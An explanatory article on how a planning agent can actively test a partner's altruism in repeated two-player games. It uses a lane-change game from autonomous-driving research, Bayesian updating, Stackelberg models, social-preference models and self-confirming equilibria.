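# Testing a Partner's Altruism in Repeated Two-Player Games to Reach a Cooperative Equilibrium

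## Cooperating with a partner whose altruism is unknown

When two agents interact repeatedly, the best strategy for one often depends on how much the other cares about the first agent's payoff, which the first agent often does not know. An agent in this position, called the planning agent, can test the altruism of the other player, its partner. The planning agent chooses some of its actions partly to learn from the partner's responses, estimates how much weight the partner puts on the planning agent's payoff, and then steers play toward the outcome it prefers. The method comes from research on self-driving cars, where two drivers have to share a lane without talking, but it relies on ordinary game theory and also applies to other pairs that interact repeatedly.

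### The lane-change game

*Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy, 2022) demonstrates the method on a game small enough to work through by hand. The planning agent, R, wants to move into a lane occupied by its partner, C, and both want to end up in front. R can merge ahead of C (A), merge behind C (B), or test C's response (E), for instance by switching on an indicator or nudging toward the lane. C can drop back (Behind) or hold its place (Ahead). Each cell gives R's payoff first and C's second.

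| R's action | C gives way (Behind) | C stays ahead (Ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead (A) | 3, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Merge behind (B) | 0, −2 | 1, 3 |
| Test (E) | 2, 0 | −1, 3 |

The −10 is R's penalty for a reckless merge into a gap that C has not opened.

If C cares only about its own payoff, it stays ahead, because that gives it 3 whatever R does, while giving way gives it at most 0. R's possible payoffs are then −10, 1 and −1, so R should merge behind, which gives it 1.

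Now suppose C also cares what happens to R. If R merges ahead, giving way leaves C 5 points worse off and R 13 points better off, and a driver with even moderate concern for R will make that trade. R should then merge ahead and get its 3 points. Giving way to a test takes more generosity, because C loses 3 points and R gains only 3. If R merges behind, nobody gives way, because doing so would hurt them both.

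So R should merge ahead of a generous C and behind a selfish one. R loses 2 points a round if it treats a generous C as selfish, but 11 if it treats a selfish C as generous. In a single round, merging ahead is better than merging behind only if R thinks the chance that C will give way is above 11/13, or about 85%.

This outcome is "cooperative" in the sense that C accepts a loss so that R gets the result it prefers. But their combined score is 1 point, compared with 4 when R merges behind.

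### Equilibrium and repetition

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. He proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. A game can have more than one. In one of his small examples, two players each get 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't, so either match is an equilibrium.

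With a selfish C, the lane-change game has a single equilibrium: R merges behind and C stays ahead. With a C generous enough to give way to a merge, that equilibrium survives and a second joins it, in which R merges ahead and C drops back. (There is a third in which both randomise, which matters less here.)

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round, and each can respond to what happened earlier. Players usually value later rounds somewhat less. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a point received next round. One point per round forever is then worth 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, merging ahead of a willing C every time is worth 30 to R and merging behind every time is worth 10, so a misjudgement that loses R 2 points every round adds up to a loss of 20 over the whole relationship.

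Repetition also tends to multiply equilibria. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) sets out the classic result. If players are patient enough, almost any achievable combination of average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than their floor, the payoff below which the others cannot push them. Players keep to a pattern because anyone who departs from it would suffer a punishment that outweighs the gain. The paper illustrates this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Below a discount factor of 1/2, the only equilibrium is to defect every time. At 1/2 many more appear, including one in which both cooperate until somebody defects and then defect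 forever.

With these payoffs, even a patient R cannot train a selfish C to give way. C gets 3 by staying ahead no matter what R does, and 3 is the most C can ever get, so R has no threat or reward to use. C will drop back only if it cares about R. If it cares enough, the repeated game has many equilibria (R always goes first, C always goes first, they take turns), and the theory alone does not determine which one they will play. R therefore wants to know how much C cares about it.

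### Types, beliefs and Bayes' rule

A game has incomplete information when some player does not know all the rules, and in particular another player's payoffs. Such games once looked intractable because R's choice depends on what R thinks C's payoffs are, on what R thinks C thinks R's payoffs are, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, stopped this regress by treating each player as if chance had drawn it from a population of different types. Each player knows its own type and the odds of the draw, but not the other players' types. In his running example, two firms compete on price, and a firm's type covers its costs, its financial resources and what it knows about its rival.

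In the lane-change game, C's type is its altruism coefficient α, a number from 0 to 1. C puts weight α on R's payoff and 1 − α on its own. R's belief is a probability distribution over α, which R updates by Bayes' rule. For each type, R multiplies the type's previous probability by the probability that the type would have replied as C just did, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose C has either α = 0.2 or α = 0.9, and R assigns a 60% probability to the generous type, α = 0.9. The generous type yields both when R merges and when R tests, while the other type yields in neither case. If R tests, R learns C's type from a single reply, and the 60% becomes either 100% or 0%. If R merges behind C, both types stay ahead, so R learns nothing from the reply and the probability stays at 60%.

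If R considers only the current round, it will still merge behind, because its expected payoffs are −2.2 for merging ahead, 1 for merging behind and 0.8 for testing. It learns nothing by doing so, and in the next round it faces the same choice with the same belief. This can continue indefinitely, even if the partner would gladly have let R in. Geary and colleagues identify this as the characteristic failure of passive inference, meaning inference only from replies to actions the agent would have chosen anyway. A test would lower R's expected payoff by 0.2 points in a single round, but with a probability of 0.6 it would allow R to gain 2 extra points in every later round.

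C's replies also affect C. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, observes that when players move several times, early moves may convey private information relevant to later decisions, and that much strategic behaviour consists of revealing or concealing it. If C understands what R is doing, it has a reason to consider what its reply reveals.

### Who leads and who follows

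The method models C's reply using a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm moves first and the others adjust. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower observes it and responds. The leader predicts the follower's reply to each action it might take, then picks the action whose predicted result it likes best. For example, if R leads and knows that C has α = 0.9, it predicts that C will drop back for a merge, so it merges ahead. If R knows that C has α = 0.2, it predicts a collision course if it merges ahead, so it goes behind.

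All this assumes that the two agents agree on who leads. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a lane change from a range of starting positions to test what happens when they don't agree. When the cars agreed on a leader, they finished in 6.25 seconds on average with one car leading and 4.87 seconds with the other. The average rose to 9.89 seconds when both planned as leaders, and to 10 seconds, the score the researchers gave to a failure, when both deferred. The researchers call this breakdown "conflict". Estimating α does not remove it, because a driver can be willing to yield and still believe that it moves first.

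### Where the method comes from

This line of driving models first treated altruism as known. *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (Geary and Gouk, 2020) weighted each car's payoffs by an altruism coefficient and assumed that both cars knew both coefficients. Geary and colleagues kept this assumption in their work on conflict. It is convenient for theory, but a car on a real road has no direct way to know another driver's coefficient.

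Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) had already tried to estimate something similar by observation in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*. They used Social Value Orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person weighs their own rewards against someone else's. Their system generates the paths that drivers of various orientations would take, compares them with the path the driver actually took, and keeps the orientation that fits best. They tested it on 92 human merges recorded on a US highway. Predictions from the estimated orientations had 25% less error than a baseline that modelled each driver in isolation, while a game model that assumed every driver was selfish had only about 5% less. This is decent evidence that drivers differ in Social Value Orientation and that the difference shows in how they drive.

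But the car in that system only watches and waits. Geary and colleagues object that drivers reveal their altruism in how they respond to others, so a car that hangs back may collect plenty of data that contains no interaction. Their alternative, first released in October 2021, added active learning to the game. In active learning, a machine-learning system chooses its own data by picking the query whose answer it expects to be most useful. Here the query is a manoeuvre. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had earlier built a planner that edged a car toward the next lane to see how the other driver would react, and the word "nudge" for such a test comes from that work. Geary and colleagues applied the idea to the choice among a few manoeuvres with fixed payoffs, rather than to the fine control of the car's path, and tried it in simulated driving.

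The approach has since become more general. Chen and colleagues let a leader choose its actions to learn several unknown parameters of a follower's costs at once, even though the follower does not always pick its best reply. They say earlier work on inferring players' costs left out the active learner, which seems slightly overstated because Geary and colleagues had described one that learns a single number four years before.

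### What the basic version assumes

In its simplest form the method takes the following for granted.

- Both players know the available actions and the payoffs in the table. R cares only about its own payoff, and C knows this. The one thing R lacks is C's α.
- C's α stays the same from round to round.
- R leads, and both players know it. C answers R's current action with whatever reply is best for C in that round, by its own altruism-weighted reckoning, and breaks ties in R's favour.
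- R sees C's reply perfectly and at once.

The first assumption matters more than it may seem, because R judges how generous C's reply is by what C gave up. If R is wrong about C's payoffs, it will misjudge C's generosity too. A driver in no hurry loses little by dropping back, and R could easily mistake that driver for an altruist.

A fixed α makes sense for one partner met many times, but much less sense for a car that passes a different stranger at every junction. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) studies the second situation, drawing a new follower type from an unknown distribution in every round. The leader can usefully learn how common each type is in the population, but testing one follower reveals only a little about the next.

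The third assumption, that C has no foresight, is probably the least realistic for a repeated game. A C that looked ahead might hold its place in a test where it would otherwise yield, so that R keeps merging behind it in later rounds. An established result in pricing theory suggests that a leader cannot learn effectively from a follower that is fully strategic in this way. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) is more hopeful, finding through an average-case analysis that the leader can still improve its payoff by learning over repeated play. This is useful, but an average over cases does not tell R how far to trust a particular reply from C.

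Perfect and immediate observation is a more realistic assumption in a matrix game than in driving. When a car slows, its driver may be giving way or may have seen something in the road, and R has to act before it can be sure which.

R first includes C's altruism, α, in C's payoffs and checks that its value would change what R should do. R then works out how C would reply to each of R's actions at different values of α. It compares the payoff it would give up by testing with what the answer could add in later rounds, and tests if the gain is larger. R updates its belief about α from C's reply, allowing for self-interest, disguise, noise and delay. Once learning more would no longer improve its choice, R stops testing and plays for the equilibrium it prefers among those C will accept.

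## Writing altruism into the payoffs and checking that it changes the outcome

Before R can learn how altruistic C is, it needs a rule connecting altruism to behaviour. The usual approach keeps the game as it is and rewrites C's payoffs, so that C still picks whatever it likes best, but what it likes depends partly on what happens to R. Geary and colleagues do this with the altruism coefficient α:

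C's effective payoff = (1 − α) × C's own payoff + α × R's payoff

At α = 1/2, a point for R counts the same as a point for C. Other researchers model concern for others differently, and some of these differences change what R should expect C to do.

### Thresholds in a prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of α more simply than the lane-change game. R and C each get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

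Suppose C expects R to cooperate. If C cooperates too, both get 3, so C's effective payoff is 3 at any α. If C defects, it gets 4 and R gets nothing, so C's effective payoff is 4(1 − α). Cooperating is at least as good for C when 3 ≥ 4(1 − α), which means α ≥ 1/4.

Now suppose C expects R to defect. Cooperating gives C nothing and R 4 points, which is worth 4α to C. Defecting gives both players 2. C will cooperate only if α is at least 1/2.

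So C always defects when α is below 1/4 and always cooperates when it is above 1/2. In between, C does whatever it expects R to do. Two players who both have α = 0.3 could settle on 3 points each or 2 points each, depending only on what they expect of each other. Moderate altruism turns their dilemma into a coordination problem, which is easier, but doesn't solve it.

Each threshold is the payoff C gives up by cooperating, divided by the sum of that loss and R's gain. Game theorists call the four payoffs *T* (temptation), *R* (reward for mutual cooperation), *P* (punishment) and *S* (the sucker's payoff). Italics distinguish the reward *R* from the player R. C cooperates with a cooperator if α ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *S*) and with a defector if α ≥ (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*).

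The thresholds can also come in the opposite order. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they are 0.4 against a cooperator and 0.2 against a defector. If α = 0.3, C would cooperate when R defects and defect when R cooperates. This is because C gives up 1 point to give R 4 by cooperating when R defects, but would give up 2 points to give R only 3 by cooperating when R cooperates.

### Two other scales

Geary and colleagues take "pure altruism" from *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993). It keeps the weight on C's own payoff at 1 and adds a fraction *a* of R's payoff, with *a* between 0 and 1. Dividing the weighted sum by 1 − α gives the same formula with *a* = α/(1 − α), so the two versions predict the same choices wherever both apply. On this scale, the thresholds of 1/4 and 1/2 become 1/3 and 1. Papers often use α for both coefficients,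 which can cause confusion because 0.5 on the pure-altruism scale is only 1/3 on the weighted one.

The real difference is that the weighted sum can represent a player who cares more about the other player than about themselves, and pure altruism can't. This matters in the simple lane change that Geary and colleagues studied, where the driver who goes first gains 1 point and the other gets nothing. A driver yields only if it puts more weight on the other's payoff than on its own. With coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and no agreement about who leads, they calculate that drivers would conflict every time under pure altruism and half the time under the weighted sum.

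Andreoni and Miller's experiments are evidence that some motive like altruism exists. Subjects who had no chance to build a reputation kept cooperating at a steady rate, even after 200 single-shot rounds, which selfish players would have had no reason to do. But the result doesn't show that those subjects were adding up weighted payoffs, because guilt or a sense of fairness could produce the same behaviour.

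Social Value Orientation, the measure used in the earlier work on highway merges, expresses the two weights as an angle. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, define it for costs, but in terms of payoffs C maximises

cos θ × C's own payoff + sin θ × R's payoff

An angle θ of 0° represents a selfish player, 45° a player who weights both payoffs equally, and 90° a wholly altruistic player. The conversion is tan θ = α/(1 − α), so the threshold of α = 1/4 becomes about 18°. The advantage of the angle is that it can also be negative, which represents a spiteful C who will accept a lower payoff to make R worse off.

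Spite seems common enough that the model should include it. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had 73 people play repeated games in which one person picks between two splits of points and the other has to accept the result. The researchers compared 476 formulas for what people value. In the best-fitting formula, participants valued their own payoff about three times as much as the other person's, which corresponds to an α of about 1/4, but about 27% of them put a negative weight on the other person's payoff.

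The figure of 1/4 is a rough guide at best, since the participants were unpaid undergraduates and the fitted formula also has separate terms for envy and guilt, which were largely independent of altruism. A person can want to finish ahead and still prefer that the other does well, and a single angle or a single α mixes these two motives.

### Concern that depends on the situation

Inequity aversion makes a player's effective payoff depend on the gap between its own payoff and its partner's. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) takes its formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For two players, C's effective payoff is its own payoff minus *e* (for envy) times the gap if R is ahead, or minus *g* (for guilt) times the gap if C is ahead.

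When C is ahead, this works out as (1 − *g*) × own + *g* × other, so guilt acts exactly like α. When C is behind, envy acts like an α of −*e*. An inequity-averse player is therefore altruistic when it is ahead and spiteful when it is behind. In the prisoner's dilemma it cooperates with a cooperator if *g* is at least 1/4, the same threshold as before, but it never cooperates with a defector, however large *g* is, whereas a C with α = 0.6 would.

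The two kinds of partner can also look alike. In the lane-change game, a C that feels no envy will give way to a merge if its guilt is at least 5/13, because staying ahead would leave it 13 points better off than R. R might take C's giving way as a sign that C cares about R's payoff for its own sake.

Hughes and colleagues report that the model has explained behavior in laboratory games, including ultimatum, dictator, trust and public-goods games. They extended it to games with many steps, where players receive rewards at different times, by comparing running averages of rewards. They then built it into groups of five learning agents. Guilt helped most in a game where someone had to clean up a shared water supply. Envy helped most in a game where the agents could overharvest a common orchard. One envious agent among the five was enough to help, because it punished the others for taking too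 much.

With reciprocity, C's concern depends on R. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, starts from pure altruism but lets the weight on R's payoff vary:

weight on R's payoff = (*a*C + λ*a*R)/(1 + λ)

Here *a*C is C's own coefficient (between −1 and 1), *a*R is what C believes R's coefficient to be, and λ (between 0 and 1) sets how much that belief matters. When λ = 0, the formula reduces to a fixed coefficient.

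Levine argues that a fixed coefficient cannot explain the ultimatum game, in which one player demands part of $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In Levine's data, 28% of proposers demanded about $5, 52% about $6 and 20% about $7, and responders accepted 65% of the $7 demands. A fixed coefficient matches that acceptance rate only if the middle group, the type that demands $6 as proposers, is indifferent between accepting $3 and rejecting it, so 3 + 7*a* = 0 and *a* = −3/7. But proposers that spiteful would prefer demanding $7, worth $3.71 to them after allowing for rejections, to the $6 they actually demanded, worth $3.43. If a greedy demand shows that the proposer is spiteful, however, responders can reject it without being so spiteful themselves.

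Levine's preferred fit has λ = 0.45, with coefficients of 0.29 for the altruistic group, −0.22 for the middle group and −0.9 for the spiteful group. When Levine applied these numbers to a different game, in which players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot or pass, average play fell about 1.5 cents a game short of the model's optimum, compared with 14.5 cents under a model of selfish players. This is a fair test because Levine used only the last move of the second game to set a coefficient. But the fit also implies that 72% of people are at least mildly spiteful towards strangers, far more than the 27% that Stanley and colleagues found. Levine's formula has no envy term, so it probably counts resentment at getting the smaller share as spite.

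In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, C responds to how R treats it rather than to what sort of person R is. C helps R if R gives it more than a fair payoff and hurts R if R gives it less. Levine objects that no definition of "fair" suits every game, though Rabin's approach seems closer to how people describe their own reactions. *Fairness in Repeated Games* applies the model to repeated play and finds that players can cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, provided the stakes in each round are very small.

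Under either version, R's behaviour changes the weight C puts on R's payoff, which is what R is trying to measure. Take a C with *a*C = 0.4 and λ = 0.45. If C believes that R is one of Levine's altruists, it puts a weight of 0.37 on R's payoff, above the 1/3 it needs to cooperate with a cooperator. If C believes that R is spiteful, the weight falls to about zero. A test that makes R look spiteful could therefore produce the selfish reply it was meant to detect. Geary and colleagues also have a driving model, Augmented Altruism, in which each driver's weight depends on both coefficients.

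### What repetition does

Suppose now that R and C play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and that R uses a grim trigger: it cooperates until C defects and then defects forever. If C cooperates throughout, it gets an effective 3 points every round. If it defects, it gets 4(1 − α) once and 2 in every later round. With discount factor δ, C keeps cooperating if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4(1 − α) + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives, for α below 1/4,

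δ ≥ (1 − 4α)/(2 − 4α)

| C's α | Discount factor C needs |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 1/4 | 0 |

For any prisoner's dilemma, the minimum discount factor for cooperation is [*T* − *R* − α(*T* − *S*)]/[*T* − *P* − α(*T* − *S*)]. Alger and Weibull (2017) derive the same condition on the pure-altruism scale in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*. Guilt can replace α in this formula. This is consistent with *Patience or Fairness?*, in which Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012) find that concern for fairness can substitute for patience.

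But R has to cooperate too, and because it is selfish, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. At that level, a C with any α from 0 to 1/4 will also cooperate. So if the two are equally patient, and patient enough for R to cooperate, R doesn't need C to be altruistic. In experiments, too, altruism explains little of the cooperation among patient people. C's altruism matters more if C is less patient than R. At a discount factor of 0.2, for example, C needs an α of at least 0.19 to cooperate.

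Altruism can even make cooperation harder, because it weakens the threat of punishment. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a C with α = 0.3 would rather cooperate with a defector than punish one, so R can defect without being punished. Alger and Weibull rework an example from Bernheim and Stark in which two players each own a good, want some of both goods, and do best by swapping halves. If the swapping breaks down, selfish players keep almost all of their own good, while players with α = 1/3 keep only two-thirds, so a breakdown hurts the altruistic players much less. In this example, the selfish pair needs a discount factor of about 0.25 to keep swapping, and the altruistic pair needs about 0.39.

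### Would knowing α change what R does?

Before testing C, R should list the plausible values of C's α and work out its own best play at each. If its best play is the same at every value, a test can't improve R's choice.

Here is the check for a single round of the 4, 3, 2, 0 game, with R moving first and C replying.

| C's α | C's reply if R cooperates | C's reply if R defects | R's best move | R's payoff |
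|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect | Defect | Defect | 2 |
| From 1/4 up to 1/2 | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 3 |
| 1/2 or more | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 4 |

R's best move changes twice as α rises from 0 to 1. An R that checked only α = 0 and α = 1 would find that it should defect at both and wrongly conclude that C's altruism made no difference. If Stanley and colleagues' estimate is roughly right, the average person's α is almost exactly at the lower threshold, so a small difference in C's α could change R's best move. But if R already knew that α was below 1/4, learning whether it was 0.05 or 0.2 would not change what R should do in a single round.

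If the players move at the same time, R should defect whatever α is, because defecting gives a selfish R a higher payoff whichever choice C makes. C's altruism then affects R's payoff but not what R should do.

With patient players, R can already get 3 points a round from a selfish C, so it doesn't need to test C's altruism to reach mutual cooperation. R would gain from testing only if α is at least 1/2, because it could then defect every round and get 4 points each time. At δ = 0.9, that would raise R's total from 30 to 40. But if R defects and α turns out to be lower, R's total falls to 22, so testing is worthwhile only if R thinks the chance that α is at least 1/2 is above 44%.

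In the lane-change game, where R has nothing to withhold from C, R's best action depends on α no matter how patient the players are. Duffy and Muñoz-García suggest another reason to learn α, because players in their repeated game can sustain cooperation under a wider range of conditions if they know each other's social preferences.

### When the choices are continuous

In a game with a few fixed actions, a small change in α doesn't affect the equilibrium unless it moves α past a threshold. If players choose speeds or paths, even a small change in α usually shifts the equilibrium slightly, and it can shift it a lot. Calderone and Oishi study quadratic games, in which each player's cost depends on squares and products of the numbers the two players choose. In the simplest case, each player's best reply to the other is a straight line, and the equilibrium is where the two lines cross. Changing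 θ changes the slopes of these lines.

As both players become more altruistic, the equilibrium moves from the selfish one toward the one in which each player cares only about the other's cost. Each component of that movement is proportional to *t*/(λ + *t*), where *t* rises with the players' concern for each other and λ (unrelated to Levine's) depends on the costs and on how the two players' levels of concern compare. If every λ is positive, the fraction rises smoothly from 0 toward 1, and the equilibrium stays within bounds that Calderone and Oishi can calculate. If some λ is negative, the denominator reaches zero when *t* = −λ. In the simplest case, the two lines are parallel at that point, and the equilibrium diverges to infinity as θ approaches the corresponding value.

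This can happen between two players who are both trying to help. Calderone and Oishi simulated two agents with crossing paths, each penalized for effort, for leaving its planned route and for coming close to the other. With both agents at 22.5°, the paths stay close to the selfish ones. But the equilibrium diverges at roughly 38° and 57° (α of about 0.44 and 0.61), on either side of equal concern.

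Real cars can't drive infinitely fast, so the infinities arise partly because the model doesn't limit the players' actions. But near those settings, a small error in R's estimate of α would change the predicted paths a great deal. In a continuous game, R therefore has to solve for the equilibrium at many values of α across the plausible range and look for places where its best action changes sharply.

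## Working out what each action reveals about the partner

When R has only a few actions, it doesn't have to predict C's behaviour at every value of α. In the lane-change game, C's reply to a given action changes at most at one value of α, the indifference point where C likes both replies equally. R can find this point with a line of algebra, then infer from C's reply which side of it C's α is on.

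### Finding the indifference points

For each of its actions, R writes down C's effective payoff from each reply and finds where the two are equal. If R merges ahead, C's effective payoffs are

giving way: −2(1 − α) + 3α = −2 + 5α

staying ahead: 3(1 − α) − 10α = 3 − 13α

Both are straight lines in α. A selfish C (α = 0) gets 3 from staying ahead and −2 from giving way. As α rises, staying ahead quickly becomes less attractive, because C puts more weight on R's 10-point penalty. The lines cross where 18α = 5, so C stays ahead if α is below 5/18 (about 0.28) and gives way if α is above it. At exactly 5/18, it also gives way, because it breaks ties in R's favour.

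| R's action | C's payoff from giving way | C's payoff from staying ahead | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead (A) | −2 + 5α | 3 − 13α | 5/18 |
| Merge behind (B) | −2 + 2α | 3 − 2α | 5/4 |
| Test (E) | 2α | 3 − 4α | 1/2 |

The indifference point for merging behind is 5/4, but α can't be more than 1. Every possible C therefore stays ahead, and R learns nothing from seeing it do so.

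The rule for thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma holds for any action and any pair of replies. If C loses L by giving way instead of staying ahead, and R gains G, C gives way when

αG ≥ (1 − α)L

If L + G is positive, this rearranges to

α ≥ L/(L + G)

For merging ahead, L is 5 and G is 13, which gives 5/18. For the test, both are 3, which gives 1/2. For merging behind, L is 5 but G is −1, because R also does worse if C drops back. In general, an action can reveal something about α only if one reply is better for C and the other is better for R. When both players prefer the same reply, a selfish C and a generous C will both choose it.

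The direction of the inequality depends on C's action, and code needs to account for this. Geary and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit on α, which is correct when C stays ahead. When C gives way to a merge, its denominator is negative, so the inequality flips and 5/18 becomes a lower limit.

If C has more than two replies, R draws a line for each and finds which is highest at each α. Suppose C could also respond to a test by easing off slightly, which gives R 1 point and C 2. C's effective payoff from easing off is 2 − α. C now stays ahead if α is below 1/3, eases off if α is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives way if it is higher. Because the lines are straight, each reply is best over a single range of α or over none. A single reply can therefore reveal more about α when C has more replies to choose from.

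### What each reply rules out

The two indifference points inside the range divide it into three intervals.

| C's α | Reply to A | Reply to B | Reply to E | R's best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/18 | Stays ahead | Stays ahead | Stays ahead | Merge behind |
| From 5/18 up to 1/2 | Gives way | Stays ahead | Stays ahead | Merge ahead |
| 1/2 or more | Gives way | Stays ahead | Gives way | Merge ahead |

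Geary and colleagues start R with a uniform belief over α from 0 to 1. After each reply, R keeps only the part of its current range that is consistent with that reply. If the current range is *c* to *d* and the reply is consistent with *c*′ to *d*′, the new range runs from the larger of *c* and *c*′ to the smaller of *d* and *d*′. When replies contain no noise, this is Bayes' rule, because R drops the values of α that would have produced a different reply and its belief remains uniform over the rest.

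Here is what R learns from one reply, starting from the uniform belief.

| R's action | C's reply | Chance of this reply | R's new range for α | Expected payoff from merging ahead next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives way | 72% | 5/18 to 1 | 3 |
| A | Stays ahead | 28% | 0 to 5/18 | −10 |
| B | Stays ahead | 100% | 0 to 1 | −0.61 |
| E | Gives way | 50% | 1/2 to 1 | 3 |
| E | Stays ahead | 50% | 0 to 1/2 | −4.22 |

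Merging ahead splits the range of α at 5/18, exactly where R's best action changes, so C's reply is enough for R to choose its best action. But R risks losing 10 points. The test risks fewer points but splits the range at 1/2. If C gives way to a test, it will certainly give way to a merge. If C stays ahead, there is still a 4/9 chance that α is between 5/18 and 1/2, in which case C would give way to a merge. R could only find that out by merging.

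After that, R has nothing left to learn. A C with α = 0.6 and a C with α = 0.9 reply identically to all three actions, so R can't tell them apart and has no reason to. Repeating an action doesn't help, because a C that always picks its best reply will give the same one again. R would learn more if C occasionally made mistakes, since their frequency would show how strongly C prefers one reply to the other. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a leader can learn the payoffs of such an error-prone follower efficiently, whereas with a perfectly rational follower the number of trials can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

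The intervals depend only on the payoffs, but their probabilities depend on R's starting belief. A uniform belief is probably too optimistic here. Stanley and colleagues estimated an average α of about 1/4, which is just below the 5/18 needed to give way to a merge. If they are right, the average person would refuse to give way.

### Why passive inference can fail for good

With a uniform belief, R's expected payoffs in the current round are

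merging ahead: (13/18 × 3) − (5/18 × 10) = −0.61

merging behind: 1

testing: (1/2 × 2) − (1/2 × 1) = 0.5

An R that maximises its immediate payoff therefore merges behind in every round and learns nothing, as it did with only two types to consider. When Geary and colleagues simulated such a car, it merged behind at once whether C's α was 0.2 or 0.9, which happened to be the right choice for α = 0.2.

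More generally, passive inference stops once the action that looks best has no indifference point inside R's current range for α. This can happen at the start or after some learning. For example, if C refuses one test, a passive R will merge behind from then on, despite the 4/9 chance that C would have let it in.

Passive inference can also succeed by luck. If R lost no points from a failed merge, instead of 10, the indifference point for merging ahead would rise to 5/8, because C would be sparing R less harm. But R's expected payoff from merging ahead would be 9/8, slightly more than the 1 point from merging behind. R would therefore merge ahead to get the points, and C's reply would show whether its α was above or below 5/8.

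Chen and colleagues rule out this kind of failure by assuming that every action the leader can take produces a different pattern of replies from followers with different costs. A leader that never explores therefore still learns, but more slowly. Over 300 simulated runs, their exploring leader got closer to the equilibrium early on, but the one that never explored eventually caught up. Merging behind breaks their assumption, so a passive R may never catch up.

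Economists have known about this problem since at least the 1970s. It arises in bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the result of the option it picks. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, modeled a shop's choice of price as a bandit problem and showed that even a seller who follows the best long-run plan may never fully learn what customers will pay. So failing to learn isn't always a mistake, since the missing knowledge may be worth less than the payoff given up to get it, but a passive R doesn't compare the two.

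*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller that is more like the passive R and always charges the price with the highest expected immediate profit. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In the main example, the curves cross at a price of 1, where a customer buys half the time under either, so a sale at that price is no evidence for either curve. If the seller initially thinks the curves are equally likely and the second is correct, its prices always drift toward 1 and learning stalls. The lost profit then grows in proportion to the number of customers.

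Harrison and colleagues fix this by having the seller charge a test price whenever its belief gets close to the point where learning stalls. In one set of simulations with 2,000 customers, the total loss was about four customers' worth of profit with a test price of 0.5. With a test price of 1, the loss was about 144 customers' worth, because the result at that price would be the same under either hypothesis and so taught the seller nothing.

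*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) helps to show which partners a passive R will misjudge. It studies a learner that always picks the option that currently looks best. A decoy is a false account of the payoffs whose best option isn't really the best, but pays exactly what the account predicts. The paper proves that the learner can get stuck forever if a decoy exists, and that otherwise it eventually does well.

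If C is generous, "C is selfish" is a decoy. It recommends merging behind and predicts a payoff of 1, which is what R gets. But if C is selfish, "C is generous" is not a decoy, because it recommends merging ahead and predicts 3, and R would get −10. A passive R can therefore mistake a generous C for a selfish one forever, but it can't keep making the opposite mistake. (Their proof that the learner gets stuck assumes noisy payoffs and one initial sample of each option. In the noise-free lane-change game, a single sample of merging ahead would be enough to prevent the failure, and a passive R never takes one.)

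### A mistake that play never corrects

R is stuck in a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines this as a situation in which each player's strategy is the best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if a player acted differently. R correctly believes that C stays ahead when R merges behind. R also wrongly believes that a generous C has a 28% chance of refusing a merge, and it never discovers this error because it never merges ahead.

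R's knowledge of C's payoffs limits how wrong R can be about C. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine develop a version of the concept in which players use what they know about each other's payoffs to predict responses they haven't seen. In the lane-change game, R can rule out a C that gives way to a test but refuses a merge, because no value of α produces that combination. But R remains in the trap because it still doesn't know α.

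An outside observer would not notice anything wrong either. Fudenberg and He (2018) point out in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* that when there are two players with one agent in each role, every self-confirming equilibrium produces the same play as some Nash equilibrium. Here, the play matches the Nash equilibrium in which C would stay ahead whatever R did.

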